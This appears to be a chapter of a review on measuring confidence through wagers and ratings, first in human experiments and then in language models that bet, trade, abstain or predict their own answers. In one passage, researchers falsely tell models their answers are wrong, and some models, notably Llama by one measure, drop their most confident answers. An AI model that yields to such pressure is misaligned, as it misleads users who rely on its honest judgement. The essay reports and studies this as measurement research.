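The 17-point rise was about the same as the rise for words. It was larger than the rise for stakes, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.089). When students preferred the card, their own answers were right 58% of the time, so they turned down a bet that was slightly better than the one they took. This is stronger evidence of knowledge without awareness than a low stake is, because fear of losing can't explain the choice.

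It is not conclusive, though. Choosing the card on 28% of the 60 strings reduced the average student's winnings by little more than one sweet, so students had little reason to think hard about which bet was better. Some may have enjoyed turning over a card, or felt after a few losing cards that a winning one was due. Dienes and Seth acknowledge that people can misunderstand random processes.

The evidence that risk aversion doesn't affect the no-loss gamble is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a correlation of 0.04, with a confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.11, and concludes that anything larger can be ruled out. With 30 people, the interval should run from about −0.3 to 0.4. The main reason to expect no effect is still the theoretical argument that attitudes to risk cancel out.

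### Scales with more than two steps

Dienes and Seth gave people only two levels of confidence. Sandberg and colleagues used four, and also asked how clearly people had seen the stimulus. They flashed a circle, square, diamond or triangle on a screen for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, and 36 people in three groups said which shape it was. One group then rated how clearly they had seen the shape, from "no experience" to "a clear experience". Another rated their confidence, from "not confident at all" to "very confident". The third group bet between €5 and €20 of imaginary money.

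Sandberg and colleagues looked at how often people were right when they gave the lowest rating. Guessing would give 25%:

| Measure | Right at the lowest rating | Increase in the odds of being right per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 27.9% | 6.3 times |
| Confidence | 36.6% | 3.8 times |
| Stakes | 42.0% | 3.9 times |

They concluded that clarity ratings were the best measure of awareness and stakes the worst, because people who chose the lowest stake often seemed to know more than their bets suggested. People also used the middle stakes less than the middle ratings on the other scales.

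The payoffs can explain both results for stakes. With four shapes to choose from, a person can know something about the answer and still be less than 50% sure of it. At even money, any bet then loses on average, so the sensible choice is the smallest stake available. A participant who knew they had a 42% chance of being right should therefore have staked €5, while one who was more than 50% sure should have staked €20 and had no reason to choose €10 or €15. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether people who staked €5 knew how likely they were to be right.

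The lowest confidence rating has a milder version of this problem, since someone who is 37% sure of an answer may fairly say they are "not confident at all". Having people rate clarity avoids the problem because the rating is about their experience, which, as Seth argued about bets, differs from confidence in the answer.

Overgaard, Timmermans and colleagues (2010), who include Sandberg, used these findings to argue, against Dienes and Seth, that asking people directly about their experience measures consciousness better than confidence ratings or wagers do. Later results have been mixed. In their 2024 review, Jimenez and colleagues cite work by Rausch, Müller and Zehetleitner in which confidence ratings predicted accuracy better than clarity ratings did. They also describe a visual experiment in which clarity ratings came out best when people gave them after identifying the stimulus, while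 confidence ratings came out best when people gave them before.

Wierzchoń, Asanowicz and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective measures of consciousness in artificial grammar learning task*, used the task with hidden rules in a larger experiment, dividing 217 students in Kraków among five scales. One group rated their confidence in four steps, starting with "I am guessing", and another chose one of four stakes from 20 to 80 złoty. Both groups judged 67% of the strings correctly. When students said they were guessing, they were right 50% of the time, the same as chance, but when they chose the lowest stake, they were right 62% of the time.

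By the guessing criterion, the same kind of knowledge looked partly unconscious when people bet and fully conscious when they used words. Students who bet had no equivalent of "I am guessing", because they had to stake at least 20 złoty on every answer. The lowest stake probably covered answers that the other group would have marked "I am not confident", the next step up on their scale. Students who bet chose the lowest stake for roughly 22 of the 60 strings, while those who used words chose "guessing" for roughly 8.

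Accuracy rose with both stakes and confidence ratings. The rise was somewhat steeper for confidence ratings, but the difference was not reliable. This agrees with Dienes and Seth's comparison. In Sandberg and colleagues' experiment, too, a step up either scale went with about the same increase in the odds of being right. Stakes did not separate right answers from wrong ones significantly better than confidence ratings did in any of the three experiments.

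The results are less consistent on whether people know things when they believe they are guessing. Dienes and Seth's students did better than chance both when they said "guess" and when they chose the card. The Kraków students did not do better than chance when they said "I am guessing". One reason may be that those with a faint hunch could choose another step on the four-step scale. They also said "I am guessing" so rarely that their true accuracy when they did could have been several percentage points above 50%, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

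### What bets can add

The best argument for bets is still Persaud's, that money gives people a reason to reveal a weak hunch. Participants also tend to enjoy gambling, as Dienes and Seth acknowledge, which could reduce boredom in an experiment with thousands of trials. But money can improve people's answers as well as their reports of confidence. Sandberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Persaud and McLeod in which the chance of winning money made people more accurate at the task, while giving confidence ratings did not. An experiment that uses bets may therefore not measure how well people judge their performance when no money is at stake.

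Bets can also reveal differences that ratings miss. *Explicit and implicit monitoring in neurodegeneration and stroke* reports that patients and healthy people were equally accurate on a visual task. Patients with Alzheimer's disease stated more confidence than the healthy group, but stroke patients and patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia did not. All three patient groups bet more than the healthy group.

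If bets measure confidence, the patients' bets revealed overconfidence that their ratings did not. But the patients may instead have cared less about losing, since brain damage can change people's attitudes to risk. The groups bet similarly on very easy trials, which suggests that the patients understood the task. This doesn't rule out a difference in how they felt about losing, because a person who is almost certain to win will bet high regardless. A no-loss gamble would help separate the two explanations, since a patient who didn't mind losing would have no special reason to bet on their own answer rather than on a card.

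Even in healthy people, bets can rise without any increase in confidence. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, a 2014 study of a game with two possible outcomes, people bet more after a run of losses but didn't rate their confidence any higher. They were probably trying to win back their losses. Loss aversion makes people bet too little for their confidence, and chasing losses makes them bet too much, so an experimenter can't correct for both by assuming that everyone is a bit more confident than their bets suggest.

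A bet on a finer scale can distinguish a guess from a mistake the person has noticed, which a choice between "guess" and "sure" cannot. Someone who presses the wrong button and notices at once knows their answer is wrong, but on a two-step scale they have to give it the same rating as a guess. Moreira, Rollwage and colleagues (2018), in *Post-decision wagering after perceptual judgments reveals bi-directional certainty readouts*, tried to separate these two kinds of low confidence by having people bet money on their visual judgements using six levels.

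A low bet could still reflect a cautious person or a hard block of trials, so in some trials the researchers asked for the bet before the judgement. That bet could reflect how hard the person expected the task to be and how much they liked to gamble, but not whether the judgement had gone well. By comparing bets placed before and after the judgement, the researchers could estimate how much of the later bet depended on the particular trial.

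People had information about being wrong as well as about being right. Certainty of being right and certainty of being wrong were both greater on easier trials, and both went with faster bets. If the lowest bets had expressed only doubt, they should have been less common on easier trials and slower to place. People who were good at recognizing their errors also tended to have a meta-d′ above their d′.

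This is good evidence that people can detect their own mistakes, but weaker evidence that they need to bet to show it, since they could instead state a 5% chance of being right. For betting experiments, the comparison with earlier bets is more useful because it removes some of the effect of each person's attitude to risk.

### Which method held up best

Among the methods that use a reward, the no-loss gamble has the best record. It predicted accuracy about as well as verbal reports did, and because people couldn't lose anything, they had no reason to hide a weak hunch. In *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious*, Mealor and Dienes used an improved version and again found that people were right more often than chance even when they chose to bet on a random process instead of their own answer. People also took longer over those answers than over the ones they bet on. Dienes worked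 on both studies, so the method still needs support from other laboratories.

For adults who can follow instructions, a carefully worded question measures confidence nearly as well as a bet and costs less. Dienes and Seth themselves recommend verbal ratings where these are convenient. Having people choose between high and low stakes at even money offers little advantage, because loss aversion affects their choices and the stakes separate right answers from wrong ones no better than ratings do. Bets are still useful with young children and animals, but the results should be easier to interpret if they can't lose anything by betting.

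Jimenez and colleagues describe another method, which uses neither money nor numbers. A person makes two judgements in a row and then chooses the one they think is more likely to be right. Someone who is generally cautious can't express that by rating both low. However, the method measures only discrimination. A person who is 60% sure of one answer and 55% sure of the other makes the same choice as a person who is 99% sure of one and 90% sure of the other.

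Dienes and Seth's two cards have a similar limit, since they show only whether someone would rather bet on their own answer than take a 50% chance of winning. Dienes and Seth suggest varying the mix of winning and losing cards, which would work like changing the odds of the wheel described earlier. An experimenter could then compare people's choices with the percentages they state.

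## What language models do when they can bet or decline to answer

Researchers can put the same choices to a language model thousands of times at little cost, but they can't reward it with real sweets. Between November 2025 and July 2026, four studies used points, play money or imaginary sweets instead. In 2026, other teams let models trade in prediction and financial markets, sometimes with real money.

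### Betting against a forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for their confidence and compared it with their behavior. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small).

The first test used a fair coin, to check that the models could bet sensibly when they knew the odds. Each model had $100 to bet in a market that put the chance of heads at either 25% or 75%, and the prompt specified either linear or logarithmic utility. The best bet is all $100 on the underpriced side with linear utility, and $33 on that side (the Kelly stake) with logarithmic utility. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every bet right. GPT-4o mini and Mistral were perfect with linear utility and within $21 of the best bet with logarithmic utility. Llama picked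 the right side but bet the wrong amounts, and Gemma picked the wrong side in two of the four cases.

The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues got a probability from each model, either by asking for a number or by reading the probabilities it gave the tokens "T" and "F". They then showed the model a market price for the same question and had it bet.

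Which side a model should bet on depends on both its forecast and the price. A model that gives Yes a 60% chance should buy Yes when Yes is priced at 45%, but buy No when Yes is priced at 70%. Each model chose the side favoured by its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time, which is worse than a coin flip.

Near ties between forecast and price can't explain the wrong-side bets. A model that forecasts 46% when the price is 45% could easily bet on the wrong side, but the Kelly stake would be only about $2, so the mistake would be small. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than not betting would have been. The bets weren't random either, since the sides each model chose under the two kinds of utility had a correlation of about 90%.

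### Could the models have been deferring to the market?

The models gave their forecasts before they were shown the price. At least 100 people had made forecasts on each question, so a sensible forecaster might well revise its own forecast after learning what the crowd thought. If it did, its bet could contradict its original forecast but be consistent with its revised one.

A model that moves its forecast only part of the way towards the price should still bet on the same side. Suppose it forecasts 70% and then sees a price of 45%. If it settles on the average, 57.5%, it should still buy Yes, but its Kelly stake should fall from $45 to $23. If it adopts the price completely, neither side offers an expected profit. The prompt required a bet, so the model would then have to pick a side arbitrarily, and would pick the side its earlier forecast favoured about half the time.

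Deference could therefore explain match rates between 50% and 100%, including the best model's 79%. It can't explain why the GPT models were usually on the wrong side, unless seeing the price made them move their forecasts to the other side of it. The prompt also discouraged deference by describing the market as inefficient and instructing the model to form its own estimate first.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. The betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print for logarithmic utility has one worked example, in which the forecast is ten points above the price and the right bet is on Yes. The coin-toss prompt had an example for each side. A model that copied the one example would tend to bet on Yes whatever its forecast, and if its forecasts were mostly below the price, it would usually be on the wrong side.

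Alternatively, the models may have made a different estimate when they bet. The "T" or "F" forecast came from a single letter with no reasoning, but the betting prompt let the model reason first. Comparing each bet with the estimate the model made in the same reply would help to separate these explanations.

Pal and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no fixed confidence on which to base its bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It tested 15 models for the kind of inconsistency that de Finetti described, in which a person's prices let someone else make a guaranteed profit. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 14 questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. A bettor who combined its answers could have made a guaranteed profit averaging 0.2% of the amount staked, and at least 1% on six occasions. These inconsistencies are too small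 to explain why a model would bet on the wrong side more than half the time, but they show that its stated probabilities may be inconsistent with each other even before it bets.

### Searching for an answer and standing by one

In their second experiment, Pal and colleagues gave the models 400 trivia questions and a search tool. They told the models that the tool would reliably give correct answers and should be used only when they were unsure. Models could reasonably apply different thresholds for "unsure", so the researchers checked only whether each model searched less as its confidence rose. They divided the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of questions answered without searching. A score of 1 means this share rose at every step, and −1 means it fell at every step.

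Most scores were positive but well below 1. They were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and for Llama's token-based confidence. A low score may mean that a model doesn't act on its confidence, or that its confidence was measured poorly. If a model's stated confidence is 95% for nearly every question, the ten groups hardly differ in confidence, so there is little variation for its searches to track.

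The third experiment tested whether models stood by their more confident answers. After a model had answered a question, the researchers told it that the answer was incorrect and recorded whether it changed its mind. They used questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and computer code. The scores work in the same way as before, with 1 meaning that the model held firm more often at each higher level of confidence:

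| Model | Confidence from P(True) | Confidence from repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Llama looks inconsistent when its confidence is measured with P(True) and fairly consistent when it is measured with sampling. Its score of −0.89 with P(True) suggests that it abandoned the answers it was surest of, while its score of 0.64 with sampling suggests that it mostly defended them.

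Asking for a percentage at the end of each answer made the three open models more consistent. Their sampling-based scores rose by 0.19 on average, but their P(True) scores rose by only 0.01.

Across the three experiments, better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17. The separate correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. Each was based on at most seven models, and with seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong link. Still, these results give developers a reason to test behaviour directly instead of inferring it from calibration.

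### Raising the penalty for a mistake

Wang and colleagues gave models a simpler choice, with no market price to defer to. A model could answer a question or decline it, and the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 9% sure at the lowest penalty and at least 99% sure at the highest. But the models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

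Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had made the decision, using the model's stated confidence and the correct threshold. These are some of the results on *Humanity's Last Exam*, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the program's decisions |
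|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The scores account for the size of the penalty, and declining every question would score zero. The program raised GPT-5 mini's score by 0.45 and GPT-5 nano's by 0.68. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence is often useful but the models don't use it.

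These scores are not enough to support the first half of that conclusion. All ten models in the study scored below zero even with the program's help, so a program that ignored their confidence and declined every question would have done better. GPT-5 nano probably gained so much because its low confidence led the program to decline almost every question. On questions this hard, a model can gain a lot by answering fewer of them, even if its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right.

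Of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash made decisions that best matched its stated confidence, but it had the worst score with the program. It was so overconfident that answering often was consistent with the confidence it stated.

The models' decisions fitted their confidence well at penalties up to 5 and much less well from 10 upwards. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a model that answered every question would produce the same pattern without changing its behaviour. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 83% to 91%, and many of the models' stated confidence levels would then be too low.

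The models may have kept answering out of habit. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks never reward a model for declining, and these questions came from benchmarks. Unclear instructions are a less likely reason, because the models behaved much the same when the prompt explicitly told them to use their confidence to decide. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may base their decisions on an internal confidence estimate that differs from the one they state. Kumaran and colleagues found that some models do use confidence to decide when to abstain.

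### Play money on other models' answers

Stakes followed accuracy more closely in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025). Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which of those answers were right. In one version they only made predictions, and in the other they started with 1,000,000 imaginary coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even money. Each version produced 5,400 predictions, in four rounds with feedback after each.

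| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Even-money stakes usually reveal little about confidence, but this experiment limited the total stake in each round to the coins the model had. With 1,000,000 coins and 150 bets to place, a bettor who wants the highest average winnings should put nearly the maximum on its ten surest predictions and one coin on each of the others. The models spread their coins more widely, but the limit still gave them a reason to bet more on the predictions they were surest of.

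The largest bets were almost always right, but they made up only 3% of the 5,400 bets. Across all bets, the four stake sizes give an AUROC of about 0.62, so right predictions were only moderately more likely than wrong ones to carry the higher stake.

Some of that difference arose because the bettors could place larger bets in later rounds, when they had also learned more about the six models. Their average holdings grew from 1 million to 6.7 million coins. But accuracy was only 87% in the last round, so timing alone can't explain the 99% figure.

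Knowing which models were strong explains more. Four of the six models got at least 90% of the questions right, while the other two got 22% and 38%. On numerical questions, the four strong models were right about 97% of the time. A bettor could therefore have come close to the 99% figure by betting most on the strong models' answers to numerical questions, without judging any particular answer. A bettor that always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the actual bettors were overall.

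Betting didn't clearly improve the predictions. They were right 81.5% of the time when models bet and 79.1% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose by 12 points with betting and 3 points without. That difference was significant, but it arose partly because the betting models started lower, at 75% compared with 79%.

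The betting models never stated a probability, so the results can't show whether their stakes matched the confidence they would have stated. Todasco states that this was a small pilot, with nine runs of each version, and that little in it made the coins matter to the models.

### Sweets for 54 language models

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that most models' wagers contained no information about confidence. It tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on written versions of 13 psychological tasks. One was the task in which Dienes and Seth's students judged strings of letters and staked one or two sweets. The models could still see the example strings while they judged the new ones, so their version tested comparison more than memory or implicit knowledge.

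The models judged 59.5% of the strings correctly on average, against 65% for the students. Thirty-seven models never varied their wager. Of these, 29 always staked one sweet and eight always staked two. They included 15 of the 24 models that clearly did better than chance, so poor performance doesn't explain the fixed wagers. One of the 15, Gemma 3 27B, was right 86.7% of the time and always staked one sweet.

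In a person, that pattern might suggest unconscious knowledge or a strong fear of losing. Hou and colleagues found that many of the models were instead choosing a stake by its label. They repeated the task with 51 of them, labelling the two stakes A and B, and then swapped the labels. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, even though it meant one sweet in one version and two in the other. Only seven usually changed letter to keep the same amount.

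Label preference doesn't explain every fixed wager. The repeat included 36 of the models that had never varied their wager, and 21 of those stuck to one letter. The other 15 may have been choosing a particular amount or responding to something else in the wording. The eight models that always staked two sweets may have played well, since always staking two is the best strategy at even money.

The models could also report their confidence in words and numbers, in a separate quiz with two possible answers to each question. They were less accurate than people but more confident, and their stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones:

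| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Average stated confidence | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.573 | 0.714 |

Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people did. Their AUROC was 0.705 across the 48 models for which Hou and colleagues could calculate it. In a group of 41 models with more complete data, it was 0.763, compared with only 0.569 for stated confidence. The token probabilities of these models therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be right, but stated confidence mostly didn't reflect it. Within a typical model, the two kinds of confidence were only weakly correlated (0.16).

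Across the 54 models, which ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, AUROC for stated confidence rose by about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in parameters. In the nine direct-answer models with at least 27 billion parameters, AUROC was only 0.026 below the human figure, although nine models are too few to be sure of that gap. Most of the models answered without reasoning first, and the study included no closed commercial models, so its results are a poor guide to how the leading ones would do.

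### Models that trade in markets

Markets provide bets with clear results, and some trials use real money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money, including GLM-4.7 (16.0%), GPT-5.2 (20.5%), Claude Opus 4.5 (25.9%) and Grok 4.1 Fast (30.8%).

Zhang and colleagues treat profit as a measure of calibration against the crowd. Their prompt told the models to estimate probabilities before betting on outcomes, but neither account values nor win rates can show whether the bets followed those estimates. When the same models traded on another market, Polymarket, a version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its bets and lost 0.09%. Someone who buys a contract for 10 cents that pays $1 if the bet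 wins needs to win only one time in ten to break even.

Poor forecasts can also be profitable. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50%. A forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the market, but still makes an average of 10 cents on each $1 contract.

The reverse can happen when there are three possible outcomes:

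| Outcome | Forecast | Market price | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 10% | 5% |
| Second | 39% | 89% | 10% |
| Third | 0% | 1% | 85% |

This forecast has a better Brier score than the market's. But a forecaster who bets on the first outcome, where the forecast is furthest above the price, loses an average of 5 cents per contract. Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster who beats the market on a proper scoring rule can expect a profit from a matching betting rule, if the market is liquid enough. The rule for the Brier score is to bet on each outcome in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. They used this rule to choose the bets in their trials, so the profits depend on the model's forecasts and don't show how the model itself would bet.

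*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) has the same limitation. It recorded stated confidence and returns for seven models on Polymarket questions from February 2026. The models chose which contracts to buy and could skip any market, but a formula set each simulated stake at $10 times the model's stated confidence. Five of the seven lost money despite stating high confidence throughout. The other two, MiMo-V2-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, gained 17.6% and 6.2% respectively.

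Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, also records both calibration and returns. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), leading models on the benchmark gave probabilities as good as the market's but failed to break even. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that every model tested on KalshiBench was overconfident and that extra reasoning made calibration worse. In Alpha Arena, a trading contest between models, stated confidence did not track performance.

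Models also bet when they would do better to hold back. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. The models could write programs to forecast matches from past results and player statistics. Every model lost money on average, and GPT-5.4 lost the least, at 8%. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made it hard to profit.

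The rules required at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays, but the bet could be as small as a penny. A model that started with £220 and bet a penny each matchday could have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5%. The models may have overestimated their chances of beating the bookmakers, or they may have taken the task as an instruction to bet seriously. Grady and colleagues deliberately made abstention difficult so that the models would put effort into forecasting.

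Luck makes all these returns hard to interpret. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested models on stock trading, and the returns from two runs of one model differed by more than half as much as the returns of the best and worst models. To test whether a model acts on its confidence, researchers would need the probability it gives after seeing the price and the stake it chooses. They could then judge whether each bet made sense when the model placed it, regardless of the outcome.

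### What a stake means to a system that owns nothing

Replacing play money with real money doesn't give a language model the motive it gives a person, because somebody else bears the model's losses. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency in February and March 2026, each traded by a copy of the Qwen3-235B model. Bad trades cost the users money, but the model had no expenses to cover or savings to protect.

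Payoffs can still affect what a model does. In the coin-toss test, GPT-4o staked $100 when the prompt specified linear utility and $33 when it specified logarithmic utility. It treated the payoff as part of a problem to solve, which is enough to make a stake informative if the model also uses its own confidence in the calculation. Payoffs can have a more direct effect in training. A study by He and colleagues used rewards and penalties to adjust a model's parameters, which changed how it chose between answering and declining.

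A researcher can therefore test whether a model's choices change as they should when the payoffs change, without settling whether the model wants anything. GPT-4o passed this test with the coin. The models that kept answering when a mistake lost them 100 points failed it, and so did the models that kept choosing the same letter when the amount attached to it changed.

Role-play may also affect the results. Todasco's prompt told each model that it was an expert gambler who hoped to earn a lot of coins. A model could imitate the way gamblers bet in its training text, including any caution or recklessness. Stakes that seem to show its attitude to risk might therefore change if it were given a different role, even if its confidence stayed the same.

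Wang and colleagues cite studies of risk attitudes and loss aversion in language models by Jia and colleagues and by Ross and colleagues, as well as other studies in which the framing of a choice led models to depart systematically from rational behaviour. Servajean and Servajean's warnings about risky answers, described earlier, also changed models' decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study in which researchers found activity related to risk aversion inside a model and altered it. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, trading agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 stock market crash and bought back late. A frightened investor might do the same, but a mistaken forecast could also have led to these trades.

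Habits of answering and preferences for labels are more plausible explanations for the models' choices than attitudes to risk. Different models could have different attitudes to risk, but these would have to be extreme and opposite. GPT-5 mini stated 67% confidence on average. To justify answering at that confidence when a mistake loses 100 points, it would have to count the loss as about 2 points. Gemma 3 27B was right on 86.7% of the letter strings but always staked one sweet. If it knew its success rate, that choice would make sense only if it gave losses more than 6.5 times the weight of gains, compared with an average of 2.74 for the people in Fleming and Dolan's experiment.

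Offering a model the same stakes on an event with known odds, such as a coin toss, can help separate these explanations. Gemma 2 9B once staked all $100 on the wrong side of a fair coin, so its failure to bet in line with its own forecasts on Metaculus questions may only mean it didn't understand how to bet.

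## Whether models can predict their own answers and successes

Researchers give language models three tasks that a teacher could also give a student taking a history exam. Before answering, the model predicts its answer or some property of it, or predicts whether the answer will be right. After answering a set of questions, it estimates how many it got right.

A model can be good at predicting its answers but bad at predicting whether they will be right. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia could predict that answer perfectly and still be wrongly certain that it is correct. The reverse can happen too. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so it would have struggled to predict which date it would give next. But if it had predicted each time that its answer would be wrong, it would have been right all three times.

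Calibration compares confidence with the truth, so only forecasts of success and estimates of scores test it directly. An estimated score tests only the general level of confidence, not discrimination, which is whether the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

A model's predictions of its own answers test privileged access, meaning information about itself that only the model has, more cleanly than its predictions of success do. Whether it will say "Sydney" is a fact about the model, unlike whether that answer is right, which depends on the world.

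### Forecasting success before answering

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The model estimates it from the question alone, whereas P(True) requires a finished answer.

*Looking Inward* cites several studies in which this kind of training also helped with new kinds of question. It treats this as evidence that models use internal information, because a rule learned from one set of questions is unlikely to fit a very different set. But some rules do carry over. For example, a model that has learned to state low confidence whenever a question contains a rare name could apply that rule to history, sport and chemistry.

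Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models predict their own success on 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each task in one attempt, and separately had them try it. They switched off the models' reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before estimating their chance.

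Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than others. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better, as measured by AUROC. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

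### Work contracts

Barkan and colleagues then gave the forecasts consequences by offering each model a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining the contract earned nothing. The model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. On average, half the tasks were within its ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per offer.

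GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate despite its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose.

Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better than before at recognizing which tasks it could do, but it made better use of the ability it already had. For example, suppose a model would succeed on 70% of the contracts in the half it is more confident about, and on 30% of the others. It would break even by accepting every contract, but earn an average of 20 cents per offer by accepting only the more confident half.

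Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much more than its stated confidence did. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of risk aversion, which they found in all the models. Caution helped in this case because it partly offset overconfidence.

They also conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts. This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models kept answering when mistakes were heavily penalized. But the contract experiment made it easier to find agreement between forecasts and decisions, because the models gave both in one line and the researchers used whichever confidence threshold best fitted each model's decisions instead of requiring the correct one. By that measure, a model that accepted 95% of contracts would score about 95% even if its forecasts were arbitrary, because a threshold of zero predicts that it will always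 accept.

The experiment can't show whether the models had privileged access. The contracts came from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. An outsider who knew which tasks language models generally find hard could have made the maximum profit without knowing anything about the particular model.

### Whether attempting a task improves the forecast

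Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 longer tasks, each to fix a problem in existing software. A model could use its tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected these estimates to improve as the model worked, just as people often discover how hard a test is by taking it.

For most models, the forecasts didn't improve much. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but also gained it, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others. One possible explanation is that a model accumulates a long record of plausible work, which looks like progress even if the repair will fail.

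Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots for their confidence before and after they answered trivia questions and interpreted hand-drawn pictures. According to Barkan and colleagues, the chatbots' confidence judgements were generally at least as accurate as people's. But many of the chatbots were more overconfident after answering than before.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was consistently better calibrated after they had worked out a solution than before. The different tasks may explain the disagreement, but the findings could also both be true of the same model. For example, before answering, a model might be 20 points overconfident on hard questions and 10 points underconfident on an equal number of easy ones, giving it an average overconfidence of 5 points and a calibration error of 15. If it is 8 points overconfident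 on both kinds after answering, its average overconfidence has risen to 8 points but its calibration error has fallen to 8.

The same study used linear probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a model's internal activity. The probes recovered substantially more information about confidence than the models stated. The researchers then trained a predictor to use a model's activity before it began a solution to estimate what a probe would find afterwards. The predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration without waiting for the answer. A company could use such a forecast to avoid paying for a long attempt that is likely to fail, although the forecast would come from the predictor, not from the model's own statements.

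### Forecasting the answer itself

*Looking Inward* tested whether models could predict their own short answers. For example, the researchers might ask a model to complete "Near the summits of Mount", and it might answer "Fuji". In a separate conversation, they would describe the same prompt and ask for the second character of the model's response. The correct answer would be "u". Asking for a property of the answer meant that the model couldn't pass by completing the sentence again. It also had to predict without writing out its reasoning.

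Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guessed the most common result. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. For instance, a model might learn to predict the second character of its completions of Wikipedia sentences, then be tested on the same task with lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after training.

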